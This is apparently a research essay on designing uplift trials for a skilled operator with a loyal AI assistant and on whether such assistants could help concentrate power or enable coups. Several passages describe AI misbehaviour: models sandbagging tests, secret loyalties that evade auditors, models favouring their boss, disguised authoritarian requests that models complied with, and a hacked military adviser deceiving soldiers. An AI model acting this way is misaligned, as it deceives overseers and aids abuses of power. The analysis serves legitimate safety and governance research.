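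Novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 who hold biology doctorates. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a malicious expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a malicious novice. That's easily possible if novices have almost no chance, but not if AI raised their chance to even one in a thousand, because the expert's chance would then have to exceed 100%.

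This arithmetic assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to have the intention, and the two historical cases give some reason to doubt that. It also leaves out people with partial training, such as an undergraduate degree in biology. There are far more of them than experts, and they can judge an answer better than novices can, but no laboratory trial has included them either.

Both sides can be right, because one describes when the danger first appears and the other describes how many people could eventually cause it. It is still uncertain whether experts gain more than novices. But the argument that experts come first requires only that they reach a dangerous level earlier, which is very likely because they start closer to it. Suppose AI raises an expert's chance of success from 40% to 60% and a novice's from 1% to 3%. The novice has the larger U (3 against 1.5), but the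 expert is still 20 times as likely to succeed.

The evidence is mixed on whether experts gain more or less from AI than novices do. Riedl and Weidmann found that less able people gained more from AI on reasoning questions, and AI slowed METR's experienced developers most on tasks they knew well. Biologists who tested Mythos Preview also felt that it helped most where they knew least, though one warned that people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The card for Mythos 5 suggests instead that people with more expertise get more out of the model. Prior experience made no detectable difference in the Active Site trial, but none of the participants had much.

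### Lessons from running the trial

METR, whose staff helped run the Active Site trial, published five lessons from it. Several explain why nobody has run a similar trial with experts. Recruiting expert teams is harder than recruiting students. Success is harder to define when the work is new research than when it follows an established procedure. Work closer to real danger also needs stricter oversight. METR thinks that these problems can be solved and that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, because the methods will take several rounds to get right.

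People who could organise the trial were scarcer than money. Preparation took a team of four more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of written biology questions. Once participants are in place, giving some of them a different model adds little to the cost.

Speed is a harder problem, because a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during this trial. METR proposes a large trial every six months or so, to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the quick written tests used in between. If a trial then revealed a danger, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

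METR also warns that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Participants may have too little time to learn to use AI well, and other companies may later build tools that make the same model more useful. Since safeguards take months to develop, METR wants developers to have them ready before any trial shows they're needed.

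## How to design a trial for one operator and a loyal assistant

Researchers can take much of the design for such a trial from published guidance. But most of that guidance is about average users or misuse by novices, so it omits some of what matters about a skilled operator, such as how many people the operator and assistant could replace together.

### Three conditions

In the framework behind the uplift and synergy ratios, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with web search and other ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI through the interface they would use in practice. The tasks are the same in every condition. Comparing the pair's scores with the AI-alone scores shows whether people added anything or only passed on the model's answers. They also advise varying whatever might make the pair stronger, including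 training, extra software tools, computing time and repeated use.

Few studies have come close to this standard. Of the nine public studies of harmful tasks in one review, four give no sample size, and only one, by OpenAI, released its data.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines, many of them about keeping the comparison fair. People without AI should get the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for the effect of the assistant. Graders shouldn't know which condition the work came from. For each claim, researchers should state the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison group, period, and effect size with its confidence interval. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

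*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting how AI models do on chemistry and biology benchmarks. The standard covers uplift trials only in some preliminary advice in an appendix, but several of its criteria would suit them. Developers should name the exact model version, list the safeguards that were active, disclose how much refusals affected the scores, and give the maximum score as well as the mean. They should also state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when they chose those thresholds.

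### How much evidence is enough

The two sets of statistical advice conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They also want studies that test many outcomes to report the raw p-values beside the corrected ones, because strict corrections can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, because early false positives could mislead a young field.

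Either choice requires more participants. Suppose the AI improves scores by 0.4 standard deviations, about the average gain the 2024 meta-analysis found when the AI was weaker than the person.

| Significance threshold | Chance of detecting the effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 98 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 162 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 166 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 248 |

Both positions are reasonable, since the harm each mistake does depends on how people use the result. Researchers could decide beforehand that a result at 0.05 justifies a second trial, and that only a result at 0.005 justifies a general claim about operators. Finding out whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many people, according to *Principles and Guidelines*. On the strictest standard, that would mean around 1,000 in each group, more than most specialisms could supply.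 When qualified people are scarce, researchers can give each of them many tasks, as METR did with its 16 developers.

Choosing the smallest effect that matters is just as important. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of U = 5, a fivefold rise in the success rate. If 5% of people succeed alone, a trial with about 77 people in each group has a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. A skilled operator who already succeeds 40% of the time could never reach a U of 5.

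Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an *equivalence test* to show that an AI makes little difference. Researchers name the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. The Active Site trial ruled out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling, so whether its result is reassuring depends on that limit, which someone has to set in advance.

### Choosing the tasks

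Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to judge how well a proxy task stands in for dangerous work. Researchers would score every task on 18 features, such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, and calculate how similar the proxy is to the real task. They would then measure uplift on many matched tasks to learn how similar a proxy has to be to stand in for the real task.

The worked example is only an illustration because it uses assumed values. It gives a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid, but a proxy with a similarity of zero would still get 68%. Researchers can't rely on the formula until they have estimated those values from real trials. The standard for "valid" is also low. The minimum correlation in the appendix is 0.25, and at that minimum, uplift on the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

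Much of a skilled operator's work is harmless enough to test directly. Researchers could give analysts the customs records from a solved smuggling case and grade their reports against what the investigators found. The cases would need to be too recent or too obscure to be in the assistant's training data, or it might recall the answer.

### Centaur evaluations

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that AI researchers should make much more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI do a task together and receive one score. One of its reasons is that developers who compete on tests an AI takes alone will build systems that replace people. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument. It may well be right, but researchers who only want to measure a pair can use centaur evaluations without accepting it.

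The most useful part for this purpose is the way of reporting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a summary of the project, writes performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The person alone scores f(0, L), and the AI alone scores f(K, 0). Researchers can then estimate how much another minute of human time or another unit of computing would add. An operator who has to choose between a faster computer and another hour of checking needs those two figures more than an overall score. The lab's own evaluations are still in preparation.

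### Cost, new models and control groups that cheat

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Interviewees repeatedly raised cost. One researcher studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, a little over half the number required in the least demanding row of the table above.

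Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing to save money. Developers would test the AI alone for basic screening, use cheap substitutes such as simulated users while refining a design, and bring in real people only near release or to set a baseline. The researchers concede that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, which is a serious weakness here because the trial needs to measure how much fatigue affects an operator's checking.

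The next objection is that developers replace models before the trial results arrive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to learn how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Occasional human trials would check the predictions. This could eventually work, but the studies in their review provide only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks. An equation using more than one or two benchmarks could fit nine numbers well by chance. METR mentions another option, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people and gives new participants the latest models.

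A model can also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who noticed that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, after an update that removed access to the old version. They suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. Researchers who want a weak assistant can avoid the problem more easily by downloading a small model and running it on their own machines, where nobody else can alter it.

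Control groups are harder to manage than in a drug trial, where participants usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Anyone can open a chatbot at home, and search engines now show AI answers to people who never asked for them. The researchers suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

Even modest cheating distorts the result. Suppose people finish 20% of projects alone and 42% with AI, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then finishes 25.5%, and U falls from 2.1 to 1.6. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first comparing the groups as originally assigned, then estimating the effect on people who followed the rules. Here the measured gap is 16.5 points, and dividing it by 0.75, the difference in AI use between the groups, recovers the true gain of 22 points.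 This correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated and if those people gained as much from AI as everyone else.

The remaining designs are proposals. They follow from the evidence on checking, practice and teams, but no published trial appears to have combined them.

### Proposal: compare the pair with teams of several sizes

To estimate the pair's headcount equivalent, a trial must compare the pair with teams working without AI. Suppose that such teams, of different sizes, attempt one-day projects like the smuggling case. The figures are invented.

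| Who does the work | Projects finished |
|---|---|
| One person | 20% |
| Two people | 30% |
| Four people | 42% |
| Eight people | 55% |
| One operator with an assistant | 42% |

The pair does as well as four people, so its headcount equivalent is four, although U is only 2.1. If the pair had finished 60%, the researchers could say only that it did better than eight people, because they hadn't tested larger teams.

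*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment that comes close to this. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, which suggests a headcount equivalent of about two. But the experiment had no larger teams, and if four people would have done no better than two, the individuals with AI would have matched four as well.

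Each two-person team in that experiment also paired a researcher with someone from the commercial side. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, while people with AI suggested a more balanced mix. The AI may therefore have replaced a colleague's different expertise more than a colleague's labour. A trial could separate these two effects by including some teams whose members share a background.

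A headcount equivalent is less precise than it looks. If each group in the invented example attempted 100 projects, the pair's true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 52%. Even if we knew the teams' true rates exactly, that range would correspond to between 2.3 and 6.7 people.

It also depends on how well the teams are organised. If people who each had a 20% success rate worked separately, and a project counted as finished when any of them succeeded, two people would finish 36% of projects and four would finish 59%. By that standard, the pair in the example is worth about 2.4 people instead of four. The teams in the table do worse than this, perhaps because their members share mistakes or spend time coordinating. Almost any assistant would look impressive next to a hastily formed team. The teams should therefore come from the same pool as the operators, practise together for as long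 as the operators practise with the assistant, and have the same deadline. The researchers should also report the figure for people working separately.

Teams that work without AI are becoming rare, so the trial should also give assistants to teams of at least one size, as the Procter & Gamble experiment did. Otherwise the trial can show that one person with AI matches four people without it, but not how that person compares with four people who all have it.

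### Proposal: choose skilled operators and let them practise

Participants in METR's first trial and in most laboratory experiments had little time to practise with the assistant. To find out what a skilled operator can do, researchers should select people for their skill at the task, test their skill with AI separately, and give them several weeks with the assistant before the measured projects begin. Three weeks of full-time use would give them about 120 hours of practice. Weekly scores would show whether they were still improving when practice ended.

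Operators should try several ways of working during practice, because an operator who learns only one method might learn the wrong one. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment on creative work in which non-experts benefited from having a language model comment on what they had written, while experts did worse when the model did most of the writing.

Practice can bias the comparison. Someone who spends three weeks on customs cases gets better at them, with or without an assistant, so the people who will work alone need three weeks of the same projects. They should also be different people from those who practice with the assistant, in case weeks with an assistant weaken an operator's solo work and inflate U. Using separate groups reduces precision somewhat, because differences between people no longer cancel out. Testing everyone before practice begins recovers part of that precision.

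According to McCaslin and colleagues' interviews, both groups should be trained to use AI, because the training can also teach participants about the task itself. Pay should also include bonuses for reaching milestones, since the people such trials are meant to represent are often highly motivated.

The results should cover the best operators as well as the average, but the top score in a trial tends to overstate that operator's true U. Suppose 20 operators all have a true U of 1.5, and the trial measures each with a standard error of 0.3. The highest measured score will typically be about 2.1, by luck alone. To avoid this, researchers can use half of each operator's projects to identify the best performers and the other half to measure them. They should also report results for a fixed share of operators, such as the top tenth, rather than the single best, because the best of 100 people will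 usually beat the best of ten.

Some strong candidates will refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, as METR found. Before assignment, researchers can ask all candidates whether they would accept either condition, then report how many said no and how skilled those candidates were.

### Proposal: vary the attempts and the time to check them

Researchers could vary both the assistant's output and the operator's attention to find out which one limits the pair's results. A trial with one fixed setup can't show this. The next table uses the earlier model of a careful operator whose assistant succeeds once in 20 attempts. Each check takes three minutes, and the operator stops at the first attempt that seems good.

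| Attempts available | 30 minutes to check | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 40 | 35% | 74% | 74% |
| 100 | 35% | 74% | 82% |

With half an hour, the operator can read only ten attempts, so producing more doesn't help. With two hours, going from ten attempts to 40 doubles the success rate, but going from 40 to 100 adds nothing. A real trial would probably give less tidy results, because people get tired and an assistant tends to repeat its mistakes. If success stopped rising well before the operator ran out of time, fatigue or repeated mistakes would be a likely reason.

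In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI improved the ideas people generated but didn't make them much better at choosing the best ones. That gives some reason to expect the operator's judgement to become the limit on what the operator and assistant can do together.

Researchers can save money on this part by generating all the attempts in advance. Every operator then sees the same material, updates to the assistant can't change it, and the researchers already know which attempts are good. They can measure how often each operator accepts good and bad work, and whether that changes between the first hour and the fifth. But operators can't ask the assistant questions or request corrections, so the trial would miss whatever they gain from conversation. Researchers could measure that gain by giving a smaller group a live assistant.

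Fixed time limits can also mislead, because an operator in ordinary work might glance at an easy draft, spend an hour on a difficult one, or give up and do the job by hand. One group should therefore be free to divide its time as it likes. If it does much better than the groups with fixed limits, the table underestimates what the pair can do. If it does worse, operators are probably misjudging how long to spend checking drafts.

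### Proposal: treat loyalty as something to vary

An assistant's refusals and divided loyalties affect what it and its operator can do together, but trials usually remove them or don't measure them. No published trial appears to have varied the assistant's loyalty. Researchers could do so in a harmless simulation by setting up one model in different ways.

Suppose each operator runs a department of a fictional shipping company and has to win as much of next year's budget as possible. One version of the assistant works only for the operator. Another answers to all the department heads and tells them about anything that concerns them. A third works for the operator but declines to write anything that would hide a cost from the company's board. Graders who don't know which version an operator had would score the results.

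If operators finished 42% of such projects with a fully loyal assistant and 33% with one that may decline, the headcount equivalent would fall from four to about 2.4, using the team results above. This drop would show how much of the pair's ability depends on an assistant that never refuses. It could be small, because a skilled operator can often do the refused step by hand. The researchers should therefore record every refusal, what the operator did next and how long it took.

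This comparison is easier to blind than an ordinary uplift trial. Paskov and colleagues point out that people in ordinary trials nearly always know whether they have an AI, so their expectations can affect the result. Here every operator has one, and the researchers needn't say which version it is. Some operators will guess, but only after the assistant refuses a request.

The versions of the assistant may differ in more than loyalty. One that follows several people's instructions may be slower or more easily confused, so all the versions should also do some projects in which nobody's interests conflict. If their scores differ on those projects, part of the gap on the others is a difference in ability. An instruction to serve only the operator may also have little effect on a model whose developer trained it to behave otherwise. Before the trial, researchers should test how often each version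 sides with the operator when interests conflict, and report that rate instead of just calling the assistant loyal.

An assistant that serves several people might even help the operator, since it could bring in facts the operator lacks or point out a mistake that a more obedient one would let through. Researchers could adapt the first experiment in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), which assigned 122 teams of three to five people to work with no AI, with one shared copy of ChatGPT, or with a copy for each member. Members of each team wanted the same result, so to test divided loyalty, researchers would have to give them different goals.

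The biggest doubt is whether the simulation is realistic enough. People may ask for things in a game that they would never ask for at work, and an assistant may behave differently when the company is obviously invented. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that some models can deliberately underperform on tests. A small difference between versions in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that loyalty makes little difference elsewhere.

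### What a small budget can buy

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that a small trial can be useful. Five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes by hand. The agent saved a statistically significant amount of time. But the trial was too small to show whether the gain differed between fields, and all five participants were coauthors, who may have hoped that the AI would do well. They published detailed logs of their sessions so that others could check their work.

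The teams require by far the most work in the designs proposed here. With 100 one-day projects in each condition, teams of one, two, four and eight people take 1,500 days of work, while an operator with an assistant takes 100. Dropping the eight-person teams saves 800 days. A trial with 50 projects for each of four conditions (one person, a team of four, an operator with a loyal assistant, and an operator with one that may decline) would take 350 days, plus practice. It could give some idea of whether an operator with an assistant was closer to one person or to four, but not an exact headcount equivalent.

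If the true rates were those in the invented example, this small trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the gap between 20% alone and 42% with the assistant, but only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the gap between 42% and 33% for the two kinds of assistant. Raising the second chance to 80% would take about 450 projects for each kind. These estimates are optimistic because projects by the same operator tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of projects by different people.

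Scoring unfinished projects step by step, as in the Active Site trial, would help. To measure loyalty, a small trial should drop the comparison of finished projects and spend its money on analyzing the logs. Fifty projects may contain several hundred requests to the assistant, enough for a fair estimate of how often it declines and how many minutes the operator loses to each refusal.

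## What follows for the concentration of power without AGI

If one person with an AI assistant can do the work of four, that person no longer needs three helpers. Replacing them removes a check on the person in charge if any of them might have refused an order or called a journalist, but it only saves money if they would all have obeyed every order and kept quiet.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, might come close to that. An assistant weaker than its operator does not come close,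 so each of the report's premises needs checking separately for that case.

### The argument and what it assumes

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and enough workers to keep the economy running. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society.

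These people sometimes refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who disobeyed orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and probably prevented something worse. Officials can also carry out an order so slowly that it has little effect, or report it to someone outside.

AI could do the work of the people a ruler depends on, without their scruples. A ruler has to earn and keep those people's loyalty, but a developer could train an AI system to obey one person. Forethought describes how this could happen openly, if a president insists that government AI put presidential orders first, or secretly, if the head of an AI company hides a loyalty in systems that the military later buys. Separately, it warns that a few people might have superhuman AI while everyone else does not.

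| Premise | Does it hold if the AI is weaker than its operator? |
|---|---|
| Rulers need many people's cooperation | Yes |
| Those people can refuse or report | Yes |
| AI can do their work instead | For some of the work |
| The AI can be loyal to one person | Mostly, since obedience takes little ability |
| A few people have superhuman AI to themselves | No |

Hadshar accepts much of this. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar expected only "moderate power concentration", within the range seen historically, if AI never improved on the systems of the time. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the best models now choose machine learning experiments better than experts do. But the most dramatic scenarios in the report depend on armies replacing their soldiers with robots, which no army has done.

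### Supporters and staff

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists use *selectorate theory* to explain whom a ruler has to please. A ruler stays in power with the support of a winning coalition, drawn from a larger pool called the selectorate. Suppose the pool has 1,000 people and the ruler needs 100 of them. A supporter who helps a challenger into power then has about a 10% chance of a place in the new coalition. If the ruler needs only ten, the chance is 1%, so supporters have much more to lose by changing sides.

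A weak assistant probably wouldn't much shrink the coalition of powerful people a ruler has to satisfy. A general belongs to it because troops obey the general, and software that writes the general's memos doesn't change that. An assistant can most easily replace staff, who matter because they do the work and know what is going on. Replacing them would leave fewer witnesses to what the ruler does.

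Research on coups also gives reason to doubt that headcount decides the outcome. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the army can succeed even if the rest would rather keep the old government, as long as they don't know that their colleagues agree.

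More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and some needed only a few battalions. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so even a small coup may involve a thousand or more armed people. A drafting assistant can't replace any of them, but it could reduce the number of planners, which would make the plot easier to keep secret.

A weak assistant might also affect what soldiers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support. The hacking would take great skill, but the adviser wouldn't have to be brilliant as long as everyone consulted it.

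Davidson contrasts military coups with *executive coups*, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their power, as happened in Venezuela. The leader fills courts and legislatures with allies, changes laws and pressures opponents. Much of this is paperwork, so an assistant could do a larger share of the work than in a military coup.

### Which work still needs people

The division between desk work and everything else shows roughly how far a weak assistant could go.

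| Work | What the assistant could do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write many versions of a decree or legal argument | Choosing one that will survive in court |
| Monitoring | Read messages and records, and flag suspects | Checking the flags and acting on them |
| Administration | Process routine files | Handling exceptions and taking responsibility |
| Force | Summarise intelligence and plan routes | Arresting, guarding and fighting |
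| Physical operations | Draw up schedules and order parts | Running ports, power stations and hospitals |
| Legitimacy | Write the announcement | Judges, commanders and voters who accept it |

A weak assistant that can run nonstop is especially well suited to monitoring. Suppose a government wants to find 100 protest organisers among a million people by reading everyone's messages. At ten minutes per person, this would take 87 staff a full year. An assistant that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,100 people, whose messages one official could check in 42 weeks. Fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be an organiser, so the assistant is far too inaccurate to use alone, but it still reduces the staff needed from 87 to one.

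Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would make it easier to enforce laws selectively against opponents. This part of the argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI. A ruler may not bother to have a list of suspected opponents checked for errors, since the errors harm the innocent people on it and not the ruler. But if a government punishes people almost at random, they have less reason to stay out of politics.

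A government that uses AI to find the organisers still needs people to arrest them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. In the monitoring example, the government can do without 86 readers but needs as many police officers as before.

People who do physical work may gain influence for a time. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual labour could become more valuable before it loses value, because it is harder to automate, and that people could use this period to strengthen institutions. Electricians and dock workers would then have more power to threaten a strike than they do today, while analysts would have less.

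Armed forces already use AI for desk work. According to Forethought's policy post, Claude reportedly played a part in the Maduro raid in Venezuela and helped with targeting against Iran. CNAS, an American security think tank, describes (2026) a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that aims for an "AI-first" force and, to move faster, accepts some risk from imperfect alignment. Soldiers still carry out the orders, but fewer staff officers may see them beforehand.

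### The chance that someone reports

Suppose a leader's staff of 100 all know about some wrongdoing, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

With a staff of ten, the chance of exposure is 10%. A leader who could replace 90 of 100 staff with assistants would therefore go from probably being exposed to probably avoiding exposure, even though each remaining person is as honest as before.

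The calculation assumes that people decide independently of one another. Colleagues rarely do, since they see the same evidence, hear the same legal advice and fear the same punishment. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | 100 staff | 10 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance | 63% | 10% |
| Half the time everyone's chance is 2%, otherwise zero | 43% | 9% |
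| One time in ten everyone's chance is 10%, otherwise zero | 10% | 7% |
| Independent 1% chances, but nobody believes fewer than three reports | 8% | 0.01% |
| The ten who stay are the most loyal, at 0.1% each | 63% | 1% |
| The ten who stay know more and have a 10% chance each | 63% | 65% |

The average person's chance is 1% in each of the top three rows, but the benefit of a large staff almost disappears by the third. If everybody reacts to the same thing, such as whether the order looks legal, 100 people are only slightly more likely than ten to produce a report. A large staff can also make each member less likely to report, because everyone expects someone else to do it. If that cut each person's chance to 0.1%, 100 people would be no more likely to produce a report than ten people at 1%.

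Other changes to the assumptions make the number of staff matter more. A single accuser is easy to dismiss, and if it takes three to be believed, a small staff will almost never produce them. A leader who cuts staff will also choose whom to keep. But members of a small staff may each see more of the plan and have better proof. Nobody can say which effect is stronger without data on real organisations, so the fall from 63% to 10% illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size.

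A single official can expose a plan by reporting it, but refusing to take part may achieve nothing if the leader can give the order to somebody else. An assistant can weaken refusal as a check without replacing anyone, because an official who refuses to draft an order knows that the assistant will draft it anyway. The South Korean commanders were harder to bypass because they controlled troops.

Forethought notes that AI systems automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious activity, and recommends that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use. A full log that a court can read might provide better evidence than 90 employees who are afraid to report. But an operator who runs the assistant on their own machine can delete the log. In the same post, Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security speak to Congress, which could raise each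 person's chance of reporting. Each member of a staff of ten would need a nearly 10% chance of reporting to make a report as likely as it is with 100 people at 1% each.

### Whose side the assistant takes

Some evidence suggests that assistants favour the person they report to even when they are not told to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models to advise a fictional company on how much to invest. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and cutting the investment would help reach it. Every model was told to be objective, but some reported to the chief executive and others to an outside auditor.

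When the company was about to miss the target, the models recommended larger cuts. The increase was 8.1% of the budget for models reporting to the chief executive and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. The difference is about $2,900 on a $75,000 budget and could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A follow-up gave stronger evidence. Models reporting to the chief executive increased the cut by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was their boss's and by 4.2% when it was another executive's.

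Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and most were old by the time the results appeared. An effect of this size wouldn't help anyone seize power, but it suggests that an assistant may be poor at giving the unwelcome advice that a good employee gives, which is a disadvantage for both the leader and the organisation.

Developers can also train models to be loyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training that taught models to complete tasks for one party without revealing information that others could exploit. The trained models leaked less and were more useful to that party. This is the ordinary loyalty people expect from a lawyer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that officials could use AI to solve the "principal-agent problem", the difficulty of getting subordinates to do what a superior wants. Solving it makes both good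 policies and abuses of power easier to carry out.

An AI assistant may serve someone other than its operator. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI called unintended. Researchers have also trained small downloadable models with narrow secret loyalties, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that these can evade auditors who see only a model's outputs. Before that work, in April 2025, Forethought had considered deliberate deception by AI systems basic and easy to discover. A ruler who uses another company's AI to replace employees who might talk may therefore end up relying on a system that somebody else controls.

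### Assistants that refuse

An assistant could also refuse to help, as an employee can. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. If Anthropic succeeds in training Claude to do this, replacing staff with Claude would not remove the check that comes from their ability to refuse.

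The training works much better on open requests than on disguised ones. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026, including requests to design a system to identify protest organisers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Hall then asked for small changes to existing software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the code. All five models complied almost every time. One fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

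AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet checked it against human judges, but differences this large are unlikely to be scoring errors. These differences also make the average refusal rate a poor measure of protection, because an operator who wants obedience can choose the least resistant model. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so an operator can run one where nobody monitors its use.

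Hall sets out the case against having assistants refuse: elected governments and courts, not AI companies, should decide what officials may do, and a request to streamline content moderation could be either ordinary administration or censorship. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint in early 2026, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions when it objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

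Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that calling a company document a constitution risks hiding who holds power over the AI. Their criticism points to a real limit on this check, because the developer can change every copy of a model at once. The copies will also mostly do the same thing, whereas officials can each make up their own minds, so in the reporting example a thousand copies are close to a single employee.

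Forethought recommends that governments divide control of military AI among several officials and require AI systems to follow the law. It admits that this requirement is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. South Korean commanders also had to judge what was legal, but they could ask one another what was happening, and they knew that others might also refuse.

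### When courts, journalists and rivals have assistants

A leader's opponents can use AI too. If everyone's ability rises equally, nobody gains an advantage, as in the first advanced chess match, where Kasparov and Topalov each had a computer and drew. This is an especially strong reply to fears about weak assistants, since many are free to download and can run on ordinary computers.

Courts and journalists don't do the same work as the people they watch. A journalist's assistant can search a million leaked documents overnight, but someone has to leak them first. If assistants have replaced the people who might have leaked them, better searching won't help. In this way, AI may weaken outside checks even when everyone has the same model.

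Access is also unequal already. A Forethought post describes an executive order that gives parts of the US government privileged access to new leading models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If efficiency doubles every three months, as it has for the best models at choosing machine learning experiments, a 30-day lead gives an efficiency advantage of about 26%, which is not overwhelming. The legislature may be at a much larger disadvantage. According to the post, lawmakers often lack access and expertise, and AI companies' contracts with governments often forbid them to keep any data. The post recommends training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges.

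*The coup that arrived early* applies the same concern to Glasswing, a coalition of organisations with restricted access to a powerful model. It is reasonable to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and to share them widely enough to prevent a monopoly, but each aim makes the other harder. The dilemma is milder for a weak assistant because there is less reason to restrict it.

When everyone has similar models, differences in skill may determine who benefits. Once chess players had engines, their results were predicted by their skill with the engines and no longer by their skill at chess. A leader who is unusually good at directing assistants could gain more than rivals with the same software, and so could a newspaper that trains its reporters to use them well.

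### Loyal staff with less ability

A ruler who chooses staff for loyalty usually has to accept less ability, because fewer people qualify. Small groups of loyalists who work in secret have therefore tended to make mistakes. An AI assistant might help them make fewer.

The formula by Huang and colleagues for someone who delegates everything and checks the results can illustrate this. Suppose an expert succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and a loyalist at 40%. Their assistant succeeds at 50%, and the loyalist notices one in five of its errors. The loyalist's success rate with the assistant is then

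0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 54%

If the expert notices 60% of the errors, delegating would give 72.5%, so the expert does better working alone. The gap between them falls from 35 percentage points to 21, so preferring loyalty now means giving up less.

With a weaker assistant that succeeds at 20% of tasks, the loyalist would get only 26% right by delegating and should also work alone. An assistant can therefore make experts easier for a ruler to replace even when it is weaker than they are. In this example it can even be slightly weaker than the loyalist, who gains from delegating once it succeeds at more than about 35% of tasks. The biology trials suggest some caution, because novices with AI often followed bad advice that a trained person might have rejected. A ruler surrounded by loyal novices would run the same risk.

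### Slower routes to concentrated power

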